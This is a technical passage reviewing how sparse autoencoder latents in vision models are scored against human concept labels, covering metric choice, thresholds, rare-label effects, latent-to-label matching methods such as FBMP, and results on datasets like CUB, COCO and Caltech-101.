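Most of the failures come from rare labels. For a unit that matches its label perfectly, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by half the label's frequency. The drop is 0.05 if one image in ten carries the label, but only 0.0005 if one in a thousand does. The mean activation difference also barely changes when the label is rare, because the average over the remaining labelled images stays the same and the few images that lost their label hardly affect the average of the much larger unlabelled group.

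The AUPRC that passed uses the yes/no labels as the predictor, whereas most vision papers report the ordinary AUPRC. Yes/no labels give only one useful threshold, so the area is close to precision times recall (0.55 in the beach example). The ordinary AUPRC, which Choi and Lim use, passed the tests on real units and failed only in a simulation where about half the images carry the label. Doubling the number of images with such a label puts it on nearly every image, and then almost any latent has an AUPRC near 1. This failure hardly matters for the much rarer labels in most concept datasets.

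These results are compatible with McDermott and colleagues' argument that AUPRC is not generally better than AUC for rare positives. McDermott and colleagues compare classifiers on fixed labels, whereas the sanity checks change the labels for a fixed unit. AUC can therefore be a reasonable way to compare two latents on "beach" but a poor way to decide whether one latent means "beach" or "tropical beach".

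Random subsets and supersets only crudely imitate the wrong names a concept might be given. When they were replaced with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, mostly the same scores passed. The paper presents passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

### Units with known meanings

For the last column of the table, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose meaning they knew, such as the output unit for a class in a trained classifier. In ten settings, they scored every unit against every candidate label, then checked how consistently the correct pairs outscored the wrong ones. Correlation had the best average rank, 1.6 among the 17 entries, and cosine similarity came second.

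This average hides a flaw in cosine similarity. Adding 1 to every activation in a model trained on CUB birds reduced cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04, although it doesn't change what a unit detects. All the other scores stayed the same. The problem should be milder for SAE latents, which are exactly zero on most images, but correlation avoids it altogether.

The experiment is weaker evidence for discovered concepts than the sanity checks are, because most of its units were trained to match a label, unlike SAE latents. The authors also advise against relying too heavily on the ranking.

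### Choosing a threshold

Precision, recall, F1 and IoU all require a rule for when a latent counts as active. Klotz and colleagues use the simplest one, counting any activation above zero. They deliberately ignore how strong the activation is, because they consider a latent that represents one thing at low strength and another at high strength insufficiently disentangled and think it should receive a lower score.

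The rule works for them because they have one activation vector per image. With an average over 256 patches, a single weakly active patch would make the whole image count. Choi and Lim, who average over patches, instead pick the threshold that gives the highest F1 for each label. This adapts the threshold to each latent, but it has to be chosen on different images from those used for the final score. Otherwise it can fit chance patterns in the test set, especially when few images carry the label.

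Network Dissection takes a third approach and counts only a unit's top 0.5% of activations. In the beach example, applying this cut-off to whole images would make the latent active on five of the 1,000. Even if all five showed beaches, recall and IoU could not exceed 0.10, and F1 could not exceed 0.18. Such a strict cut-off can therefore produce low scores even for a perfect unit.

An SAE's design can impose a similar limit. Klotz and colleagues allow 32 active latents per image in most of their SAEs, to match the average number of attributes in a CUB image. In their largest dictionary, with 4,096 latents, the average latent is active on at most 0.8% of the images, while the average attribute applies to about 10%. A latent and an attribute with these frequencies could reach an F1 of at most 0.14. Some latents can score much higher, because how often they are active varies widely around the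 average.

A strict cut-off also leaves out what a unit responds to at lower activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the non-zero activations of units in ResNet18, a convolutional network, into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three labels with the highest IoU. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They judged that about 85% of 128 randomly chosen units responded to unrelated things somewhere in their activation range, though they acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%.

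But counting every activation above zero may not be right either. In the lowest range, 93% of the units matched only vague combinations such as "black or blue or grey", and the researchers got the same kind of labels from untrained networks. This never happened in the two highest ranges. Weak activations of ordinary units therefore seem to be mostly noise for these labels. SAE training pushes weak activations to zero, so the problem may be smaller for latents, though the study did not include any.

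Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that correlation beat F1 on the known units because F1 depends on a threshold, and no single threshold suits every unit. In each setting, they counted the same fraction of images as active for every unit when computing F1. Fitting a threshold to each label, as Choi and Lim did in their evaluation, might narrow the gap.

### Rare and common labels

Suppose the share of beach images in the dataset changes, but the beach latent is still active on 80% of the images with beaches and 2.1% of those without.

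| Images with the label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 50 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 5 of 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The latent is as good in the last row as in the first, but it has more images on which it can be wrong and fewer on which it can be right. A latent with an F1 of 0.27 for a rare label may therefore be better than one with an F1 of 0.6 for a common label.

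The scores also differ in their chance levels. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) notes that random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the label, but an AUPRC equal to the label's frequency $\pi$. A latent that is active on every image has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. When each image has exactly one of $m$ labels, the average frequency is $1/m$, so the average chance-level AUPRC is about 0.01 for the 102 categories of Caltech-101, 0.02 for the 47 textures of DTD, 0.14 for the seven emotions of RAF-DB and 0.25 for the four backgrounds of Waterbirds. An AUPRC of 0.6 is about 28 times chance for a typical texture but about four times chance for a typical emotion.

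In the experiment on known units, almost every score identified the correct pairs when the labels were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, each covering 0.1% of the images, with ordinary AUPRC at 0.9999 and precision at 0.999. After Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, AUPRC fell to 0.11 and precision to 0.08, while F1 stayed at 0.88 and correlation at 0.94. A unit for beagles is also precise for "dog" and "animal", and it probably activates more strongly on other dogs than on furniture, so wrong pairs with broad labels got very high AUPRC and precision.

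It is safer to compare different latents or SAEs on the same label and the same images. If someone has to compare labels, they can recompute precision for a common reference frequency $\pi_0$ from the share $h$ of labelled images and the share $f$ of unlabelled images that activate the latent:

$$\text{precision at } \pi_0 = \frac{\pi_0 h}{\pi_0 h + (1-\pi_0) f}.$$

Another option is to subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets on the same label. Neither correction helps much if the original estimate is unreliable, as it often is for rare labels. *Resolving power* (2023) warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and positives are rare.

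Labelling errors also distort the scores more when the label is rare. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. At that rate, a single worker labelling the 1,000 images would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 beaches but also mark about 124 other pictures. A latent that detected beaches perfectly would have a recall of 0.26 and an F1 of 0.40 against that worker's labels.

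When only a sample of the images is labelled, the sample can miss a rare concept entirely. If one image in a thousand shows the concept, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. A common shortcut is to take half the sample from the unit's strongest activations and half at random, but correlation computed this way failed the extra-labels test because it behaves much like precision. The crowdsourcing study instead used an image-text model to estimate which images would be most informative, sampled those more often, and corrected for the uneven sampling. This method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about one-thirtieth as many labelled images.

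## Matching concepts to labels

An SAE with 32,768 latents offers 32,768 candidates for the label "beach", and they come without names. Evaluators usually let the labels pick the candidate: they score every latent against the label and keep the best one. Choi and Lim do this in four steps:

1. On the training images, compute every latent's AUPRC for the label.
2. Keep the latent with the highest AUPRC.
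3. Choose the activation threshold that gives this latent the highest F1.
4. Keep the latent and the threshold fixed, and compute the final scores on test images.

They match latents to segmentation masks in the same way, using patches instead of images. The approach also applies to models other than SAEs. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers that learn their own unlabelled concepts, and scored those concepts by pairing each human label with the concept that matched it best.

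### Why the test images must be new

Suppose a set of 200 images contains four with the label, and every latent is active on four images picked at random. No latent has anything to do with the label, and the expected F1 of any one of them is 0.02. But the best of many looks much better:

| Random latents to choose from | Average F1 of the best one on the same images | Expected F1 of that latent on new images |
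|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 128 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 32,768 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

Among 32,768 such latents, about 58 are active on exactly two of the four labelled images by chance. Someone who chose and scored a latent on the same images would report an F1 of at least 0.5 for a meaningless latent, a mistake that scoring it on new images would reveal.

They don't correct the choice of latent, though. Even if the dictionary also contains a latent that really tracks the label, with an F1 of 0.5 on the training images, one of those 58 lucky latents may be chosen instead. The test score will then be close to zero even though a better latent was available. For rare labels, a held-out score can therefore make an SAE look worse than it is.

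Splitting the data into training and test sets also does not protect against coincidences that hold in both sets, such as turtles appearing on beaches.

### Why one latent may not be enough

Even with unlimited labelled images, the best single latent can be a poor match for a concept, because SAE training does not directly reward giving each human concept its own latent. Klotz and colleagues list three kinds of mismatch. In feature splitting, several latents share one concept, for instance one for dogs' faces and another for dogs running. In feature absorption, a general latent is inactive on cases that a specialised latent covers, so a "dog" latent may be active on every breed except beagles. In feature composition, concepts that occur together merge into one latent.

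The sparsity penalty helps explain absorption. Suppose the model represents a beagle as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, "dog" and "beagle", and that all decoder directions also have length 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs the beagle with both latents at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the beagle latent's direction instead points halfway between the two, that latent reconstructs the same vector alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$. The dog latent is still useful for other breeds but is now inactive on beagles. If beagles make up a fifth of the dog images, its recall for the label "dog" can't exceed 0.8, and its F1 can't exceed 0.89.

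The sparsity penalty also produces composition, where one latent combines several concepts. If sea and sky always appear together, one latent at strength 1.41 can replace two at strength 1, which lowers the total activation. *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, treats absorption and composition as known problems of using sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability.

The encoder can also make a latent with the right direction match its label poorly, by activating it on the wrong inputs. It estimates all the strengths in a single pass, which is fast but inexact. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,072 known directions and trained a standard ReLU SAE on them. The SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but its strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. When the researchers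 kept the directions fixed and optimised the strengths separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975.

### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

When a label is split across several latents, it can be counted as detected if any latent in a chosen set is active. Klotz and colleagues build this set, which they call a coalition, with Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). The method adds one latent at a time, choosing each to find images that the earlier ones missed. Simply taking the few latents with the best individual scores often fails because they tend to find the same images.

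Let $y$ be the list of yes/no labels over all images and $z_l$ the yes/no activations of latent $l$. The algorithm keeps two further lists: the residual $r$, which marks labelled images not yet found, and the approximation $\hat{y}$, which marks every image on which some chosen latent is active. At the start, $r = y$ and $\hat{y}$ is all zeros. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the latent that best matches the residual: $l^* = \arg\max_l F_\beta(r, z_l)$.
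2. Remove the images it covers from the residual: $r \leftarrow r \wedge \neg z_{l^*}$.
3. Add them to the approximation: $\hat{y} \leftarrow \hat{y} \vee z_{l^*}$.
4. If the F1 between $y$ and $\hat{y}$ has not improved, stop and discard the new latent. Otherwise keep it and continue, up to a maximum of $k$ latents.

Suppose images 1 to 6 carry the label, the remaining images don't, and there are three latents:

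| Latent | Active on images | F1 with the full label | F1 with the residual after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 1–3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 5–6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two best single latents are A and B. Together they cover images 1 to 4, which A already covers alone, so their F1 stays at 0.80. FBMP also starts with A, which leaves images 5 and 6 in the residual. On this residual, B scores 0 and C scores 1. The coalition of A and C covers all six images and reaches an F1 of 1.0. The residual is then empty, and the algorithm stops.

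The paper's overall score, MATCHScore, averages the coalitions' F1 scores over all labels. The printed formula joins the latents in a coalition with AND, but the algorithm joins them with OR. AND must be a misprint because A and C are never active on the same image, so it would give the perfect coalition an F1 of zero. In the paper's later test with edited images, a concept also counts as active if at least one of its latents is active.

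OR suits splitting and absorption, where different latents cover different examples of one concept. It can't represent a concept that requires two features to occur together. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with "striped belly", which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and another for the belly, but the OR of these two is active on any bird that has stripes anywhere or a visible belly. Identifying striped bellies would take something closer to AND, and even that would accept a bird with striped wings and a plain belly. OR can't handle composition either, because it can add images to a merged latent but never remove any.

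They prefer $\beta = 0.5$ in the first step for the same reason, since a later latent can't undo a false positive. With $\beta = 1$, the score rises quickly after the first choice and then tends to stall. Lower values require larger coalitions but usually reach a higher final score.

FBMP may not find the best coalition. Finding the best subset is computationally intractable in general, so a greedy search is the usual compromise. The search can miss the best coalition because it compares each latent with the residual, where images already covered count as errors. In the example, a latent active on images 3 to 6 would complete the label perfectly after A, but its precision on the residual is only 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, a latent active on image 5 alone would score higher, so the algorithm would pick it over the first.

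### Correcting for the size of the dictionary

A larger dictionary contains more latents that match a label by luck, and a coalition has several chances to use them. Klotz and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE that they never trained, leaving its weights random. Its matching score rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents, on both CUB and COCO and with embeddings from both CLIP and DINOv2. They therefore report an adjusted score,

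$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{rng}},$$

where $F_{1,\text{rng}}$ is the score of an untrained SAE under the same matching procedure.

The subtraction removes more than the effect of luck, because the untrained SAE still receives real CLIP or DINOv2 embeddings. A random direction may therefore separate some birds from others based on real visual differences. The subtraction also can't replace new test images, since it corrects the average score but doesn't identify which matches are lucky. Klotz and colleagues describe no separate test split for the matching. Using both the subtraction and new test images would be better, particularly for rare labels.

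### Results on CUB and COCO

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on the class token of the model's last layer, which gives one vector per image. They used the 312 bird attributes of CUB and the 80 object categories of COCO as labels, and allowed coalitions of up to three latents. The table shows how the adjusted score changes as the dictionary grows from 128 to 4,096 latents.

| SAE type | CUB, CLIP | CUB, DINOv2 | COCO, CLIP |
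|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512, then falls | peaks sharply at 512, then falls | stable or rising at larger sizes |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256, then falls | peaks at 256, drops at 512, partly recovers | stable or rising at larger sizes |
| TopK | rises to 2,048, falls at 4,096 | rises to 2,048 | rises, then levels off |
| JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | rises to 4,096, the highest of the four | rises, levels off around 2,048 |

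With DINOv2, the COCO trends were similar, except that JumpReLU scored close to zero with 128 or 256 latents.

Scores were higher on COCO than on CUB. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to COCO's shorter list of more distinct categories. A giraffe, for example, differs more from a horse than a yellow crown does from a yellow throat. On CUB, every SAE remained well below a linear probe, a classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings. CUB's labels contain many errors, but these can't easily explain the gap, because the probe has to match the same labels. Much of the attribute information is in the embeddings but not in any single latent or small coalition of latents.

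The peaks on CUB at 256 or 512 latents may reflect overfitting to a small dataset rather than a natural size for a bird dictionary. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the reconstruction error on test images grew with dictionary size. The sparsity limit may also matter. With a dictionary of 256, the average latent is active on 12.5% of images, close to the average attribute's 10%, but with larger dictionaries it is active on far fewer. This fits the early peaks but doesn't explain why TopK SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents.

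The CUB score of a TopK SAE with 1,024 latents peaked at 16 to 32 active latents and fell sharply beyond that. On COCO, the score was stable up to 32 and then declined. Large TopK dictionaries had higher matching scores on CUB, but this advantage didn't carry over to tests with edited images, so the higher scores are weak evidence of better concepts.

Coalitions scored higher than single latents for every type of SAE. Their unadjusted score can't be lower, because with $\beta = 1$ FBMP starts with the best single match and adds other latents only if they raise F1. The advantage after subtracting the untrained baseline is more informative, because the baseline's latents can also be combined. For JumpReLU on CUB with CLIP, the single-latent score slowly fell as the dictionary grew while the coalition score mostly rose, as one would expect if larger dictionaries split the attributes more finely.

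The order of selection also matters. For a Matryoshka SAE on COCO, joining the ten best individual latents gave an adjusted score of 0.08 when the SAE had 256 latents and 0.16 when it had 2,048. FBMP, also limited to ten latents, reached 0.34 and 0.40. Its scores changed little beyond three latents, so Klotz and colleagues made three the default. When they allowed 20 on CUB, half of the attributes used at most five latents, and very few used more than ten. They regard combinations this large as a sign that the SAE has not properly learned the attribute. That seems right, because a list of a dozen latents can describe almost any set of birds even if none of the latents represents what the birds have in common.

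A matching method that uses activation strengths instead of yes/no values was competitive with FBMP on COCO for small and medium dictionaries. On CUB, its adjusted scores stayed close to zero, and with a single latent it did worse than the untrained SAE.

### Dividing by the linear probe

A low matching score has at least two possible causes. The SAE may have failed to isolate the concept, or the model's activations may hardly contain it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, separate these by dividing the F1 of the best single latent by the F1 of a linear probe:

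$$\text{Normalized F1} = \frac{100}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{\text{F1 of the best latent for } c}{\text{F1 of the probe for } c}.$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains only classes on which the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6, since we would learn little about the SAE from a latent's failure on a class where the probe also does poorly. If a latent has an F1 of 0.45 on a class and the probe has 0.9, the class contributes 0.45/0.9, or 50%.

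They applied this to the individual patches of ADE20K images, using DINOv2 activations and dictionaries of 3,072 latents. The table shows two of their four SAE types and the share of the activation variance that each reconstructs.

| Active latents per patch | TopK: variance reconstructed | TopK: normalized F1 | ReLU: variance reconstructed | ReLU: normalized F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 40.8% | 51.5% |
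| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 50.5% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 74.4% | 44.4% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 85.4% | 27.8% |

Even in the best case, a single latent reaches less than 60% of the probe's F1. Allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the latents match the labels less well, so choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction error would mean picking the ones with the worst match.

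Mencattini and colleagues trace part of the gap to concepts being split within a single image. A latent that should cover a lawn has holes in its activation map, and neighbouring patches of the same lawn activate different latents. Standard SAE training treats each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole region over one that covers scattered pieces. Mencattini and colleagues added loss terms that encourage neighbouring patches to share some of their latents, and changed the encoder to take in a patch's neighbours. These changes raised the normalized F1 of TopK SAEs with 16 active latents from 57.5% to 65.4%, but lowered the variance reconstructed from 70.4% to 52.4%. Some of the mismatch with human labels therefore comes from how people train SAEs.

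Their score is lenient in two respects. For each class, it counts only patches from images that contain the class, so a grass latent is not penalized for activating on green carpets in rooms without grass. It also selects the best latent using the same images on which it computes the score, although the SAE was not trained on those images.

The three kinds of matching serve different purposes:

| Matching | What the score measures | What can lower it |
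|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | how well one latent can stand in for the label | splitting, absorption, composition, or a model that lacks the information |
| Many-to-one | how well a few latents can do so together | composition, concepts that need AND, or a model that lacks the information |
| Probe-normalised | how close one latent comes to a classifier trained with labels | splitting, absorption and composition |

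One-to-one matching suits someone who wants to monitor or switch off a single latent and needs to know how much of the concept it will miss. A large gap between the one-to-one and many-to-one scores suggests that the SAE has split the concept across several latents. The probe-normalised score is more useful for comparing SAEs trained on different models, because it doesn't penalise an SAE when the underlying model barely represents a class.

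A related method, in *SPARC* (2025), fits a small classifier to the strength of one latent at a time and uses a loss to measure how uncertain its predictions are. Across 432 labels from Open Images, a large photo collection, the average loss was below 0.69, the loss from guessing on balanced labels. Doing better than guessing is a low bar, and the paper cautions that differences in this loss don't necessarily reflect interpretability.

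### What a match chosen with labels can prove

SAE training uses no concept labels, but matching does, so the test as a whole is partly supervised. The amount of supervision is small, because choosing one latent out of 32,768 takes at most 15 bits of information from the labels, equivalent to 15 yes/no answers, plus a little more for the threshold. A linear probe, by contrast, uses the labels to fit a separate weight for every dimension of the activation. Since matching only selects a latent and sets a threshold, a latent that scores well on new images must have made nearly the same distinction as the label before matching began.

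A good match between latents and labels may not be due to SAE training. In language models, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.69 on a test that picks latents by label, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

A high score also does not establish that a latent represents the label. For the COCO label "sports ball", Klotz and colleagues found a latent whose four most activating images all show tennis, one of them without a visible ball. The latent may well represent tennis. For "orange upperparts" on CUB, three of the four top images for the matched coalition show birds with orange underparts, so the latents seem to represent the colour but not its position.

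Matching also assigns a coalition to a label when no coalition corresponds to it. Very few CUB photographs show purple underparts, and none of the four top images for the coalition matched to that label shows them. A list of matches without scores would still include "purple underparts".

Several labels can also match the same latent. One latent for "yellow" could be part of the match for yellow heads, yellow crowns and yellow throats, so 312 matched attributes needn't correspond to 312 different concepts. Evaluators can prevent this by allowing each latent only one match, as Choi and colleagues do when they compare learned directions with known ones in artificial data. With human labels, this rule would penalise an SAE for representing a colour once and reusing it, which is arguably what a good dictionary should do. Reporting the number of distinct matched latents alongside the score avoids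 this penalty.

Finally, a high score doesn't show that someone without labels would have recognised the concept. They would have to look at the images that activate the latent and propose a name. A stricter test would have people name the latents this way first, then use the labels only to check the names. Scores would probably be lower, because a latent named "seaside holiday" might never be tested as "beach".

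## Results on objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions

Choi and Lim tested single latents against human labels for more kinds of attributes than the other evaluators discussed here. They built ConceptScope to find biases in image collections, such as sea turtles nearly always appearing on beaches. Before using latents for this, they checked whether the latents matched the labels in six datasets.

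They trained a standard ReLU SAE on activations from layer 23 of 24 in CLIP's "Large" version, using the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. They matched a latent to each label using up to 100 training images per class from the labelled dataset, and scored the match on the full test split. Some datasets have fewer than 100 training images per class, such as Caltech-101, which has only about 30.

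Choi and Lim kept 3,103 of the 32,768 latents as interpretable. They discarded latents whose activation on a whole image never exceeded 0.5 anywhere in ImageNet, and latents whose average activation was above 0.1. They chose the 0.5 limit because, in their experience, stronger activations corresponded to clear concepts and weaker ones did not. Both rules depend only on how strong and how common the activations are, so a latent could be counted as interpretable without anyone having checked and understood it.

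### Scores for six kinds of attribute

For comparison, Choi and Lim captioned every image with two open models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, and had a language model decide whether each caption implied the attribute. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the labels of each dataset. The last column is the F1 of a detector that marks every image as positive, assuming all labels in a dataset are equally common.

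| Attribute (dataset) | SAE, F1 | SAE, AUPRC | LLaVA-NeXT, F1 | BLIP-2, F1 | Always positive, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 0.83 ± 0.21 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.61 ± 0.35 | 0.64 ± 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.57 ± 0.20 | 0.57 ± 0.23 | 0.40 ± 0.21 | 0.38 ± 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 0.37 ± 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Facial attributes (CelebA) | 0.81 ± 0.11 | 0.85 ± 0.13 | 0.62 ± 0.24 | 0.27 ± 0.24 | depends on the attribute |
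| Emotions (RAF-DB) | 0.55 ± 0.18 | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.18 | 0.24 ± 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Actions (Stanford 40) | 0.78 ± 0.13 | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.80 ± 0.16 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.43 | |

These scores are high for single latents that were not trained to match labels. The average varied little between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across four SAEs trained from different random starting points.

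The last column changes the order of the results somewhat. Backgrounds and actions both have an F1 of 0.78, but there are only four backgrounds, so a detector that is always positive reaches 0.40. On a scale where an always-positive detector gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, the SAE scores about 0.83 for objects, 0.77 for actions, 0.63 for backgrounds, 0.55 for textures and 0.40 for emotions. Emotions are clearly weaker than textures on this scale, although the two look equally weak in the original table.

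Scores also vary widely between labels. F1 can't exceed 1, so a mean of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.21 implies that many objects score close to 1 while some score far lower. Someone who wants to use the latent for a particular object needs the score for that object.

The score of 0.81 for faces covers only the 16 CelebA attributes that Choi and Lim selected, so it reflects the easier part of CelebA. Common attributes also raise the score. If three quarters of the faces were labelled "young", a latent active on every face would get an F1 of 0.86 for that attribute.

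Averaging over patches might have weakened the results for small attributes. An earring that activates its latent on two of 256 patches contributes very little to the image's average. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), a study of how transformers encode concepts, proposes detecting a concept from its most strongly activated tokens instead. With the best SAE unit for each labelled concept, this method did about as well as averaging on the image datasets. Averaging therefore probably didn't hurt ConceptScope's results much overall, though it may have for the smallest attributes.

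### The comparison with captions

The SAE beat the captions on five of the six datasets, while LLaVA-NeXT led by 0.02 on actions. Scores vary so much across the 40 actions that this difference is too small to be meaningful. But the captions were at a disadvantage throughout, because only the SAE had labelled examples, which determined both the latent and its threshold. The examples were not used to adjust the captioning prompt or to learn that "light-colored hair" in a caption usually goes with the label "blond hair".

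The captioning models also never received the question. Their prompt was "Describe this image in detail", and a description can be accurate without mentioning a necklace or the trees behind a bird. The precision and recall figures suggest that such omissions explain much of the gap:

| | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

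On facial attributes, LLaVA-NeXT had higher precision than the SAE (0.88 against 0.77) but much lower recall (0.53 against 0.87). Its captions were usually right about the attributes they mentioned, but they left out many. On actions, the captions did as well as the SAE. Actions are the one kind of attribute that a caption will nearly always mention, since what a person is doing tends to be the main subject of the picture.

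Some captions were wrong or vague. For a drawing of an ant, BLIP-2 wrote about a fly and a bee, and LLaVA-NeXT about a grasshopper. LLaVA-NeXT described a "bubbly" texture as irregular shapes and lines, and a man fishing as standing on a grassy bank. Still, a fairer test would ask a vision-language model directly whether each attribute is present. The two captioning models are also small, with 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, and rather old.

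Single CLIP neurons, an untrained SAE or a linear probe would be more informative comparisons than captions for judging whether SAE training produced good concepts. Choi and Lim included none of these and explain that directly comparable baselines did not exist, but Klotz and colleagues later used an untrained SAE and a linear probe for the same kind of matching. Without such baselines, the mean F1 of 0.72 shows that single latents in this dictionary track many human labels, but not how much of the score is due to SAE training. Training would account for much less of the score if the best single CLIP neuron reached 0.65 than if it reached 0.2.

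CLIP could also have done the task without an SAE, by measuring the similarity between each image and the label's text. Choi and Lim computed these similarities, but for another purpose.

### Agreement with CLIP's own similarity scores

They wanted to know whether a *stronger* activation means that the concept is more clearly present, which yes/no labels can't show. They therefore treated CLIP's similarity between the image and the label's text as a substitute for the truth. For each label, they proceeded as follows:

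1. Keep only the images on which the matched latent is active.
2. Sort them by activation and divide them into 100 groups of equal size.
3. Average the activation and the CLIP similarity within each group.
4. Compute the correlation between the two sets of 100 averages.

The mean Pearson correlation was 0.71, ranging from 0.55 for textures to 0.90 for actions. The mean Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the groups, was 0.65.

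This is weaker evidence than it appears, mainly because the third step averages over images, which removes most of the differences between individual images and leaves the trend. Suppose 10,000 images activate the latent, giving 100 images per group, and the correlation across single images is only 0.1. Averaging over 100 images cuts the random scatter to a tenth, and the correlation between the group averages rises to about 0.7. So a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a latent whose strength barely predicts how clearly a given image shows the concept.

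The latent's activation and the similarity score are also not independent. The latent reads CLIP's layer 23, and CLIP computes its image embedding from the same activations one layer later. If CLIP mistakes fear for surprise, the latent and the similarity score can be wrong in the same way and still agree. The correlations also don't follow the human labels very closely. Objects had the highest F1 of the six kinds of concept but the second-lowest Pearson correlation, at 0.64.

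### The same kind of test on other SAEs

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi and colleagues reused the approach to compare seven dictionary-learning methods on CLIP and DINOv2. They were mainly interested in a new method, ConSDL, which replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. They wanted to check that ConSDL did not make the latents worse at capturing labelled classes.

The test differs from ConceptScope's in several ways. Choi and colleagues kept the texture and emotion datasets and added ImageNet, SUN397 (scenes), Food-101 and Caltech-256 (objects), but included no datasets for actions or facial attributes. They used smaller versions of the models and 50 training images per category. They also chose latents differently, dividing each latent's activations by its average non-zero strength and then ranking the latents by the difference in mean activation between positive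 and negative training images. The "best one" score uses the activation of the top-ranked latent directly as the prediction. The "best five" score uses a logistic regression trained on the top five.

The table shows the AUPRC averaged over the six datasets, for dictionaries of 12,288 latents with about 128 active at a time.

| Method | CLIP, best one | CLIP, best five | DINOv2, best one | DINOv2, best five |
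|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

No method is best in every setting. ConSDL scores highest on CLIP with single latents, but MP-SAE scores higher with five, and most SAEs score higher than ConSDL on DINOv2. MP-SAE selects latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains what the earlier ones left unexplained. The plain ReLU SAE, the oldest design in the list, does as well as most of the newer ones. Apart from iSAE, the methods differ little on DINOv2, with best-one scores from 0.42 to 0.45.

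The very low best-one scores of iSAE may come from the scoring method. Its latents can be positive or negative, so one latent can represent two opposite things, and the test mixes them together by taking the absolute value of the activation. iSAE comes much closer to the others with five latents and a classifier that can use the sign.

ConSDL's result on CLIP is a little surprising because it tends to divide broad concepts more finely, which might be expected to lower its best-one score. For example, a ReLU SAE has one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL has separate latents for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. In an image-level test, dividing a concept into parts lowers the score less than dividing it into subtypes, because most pictures of a bottle also show its neck, so a latent for one part can still detect most of the images.

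The scores for the individual datasets are more useful for comparing kinds of attribute. These are the best-five scores of the TopK SAE:

| Dataset | Number of labels | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 101 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 256 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
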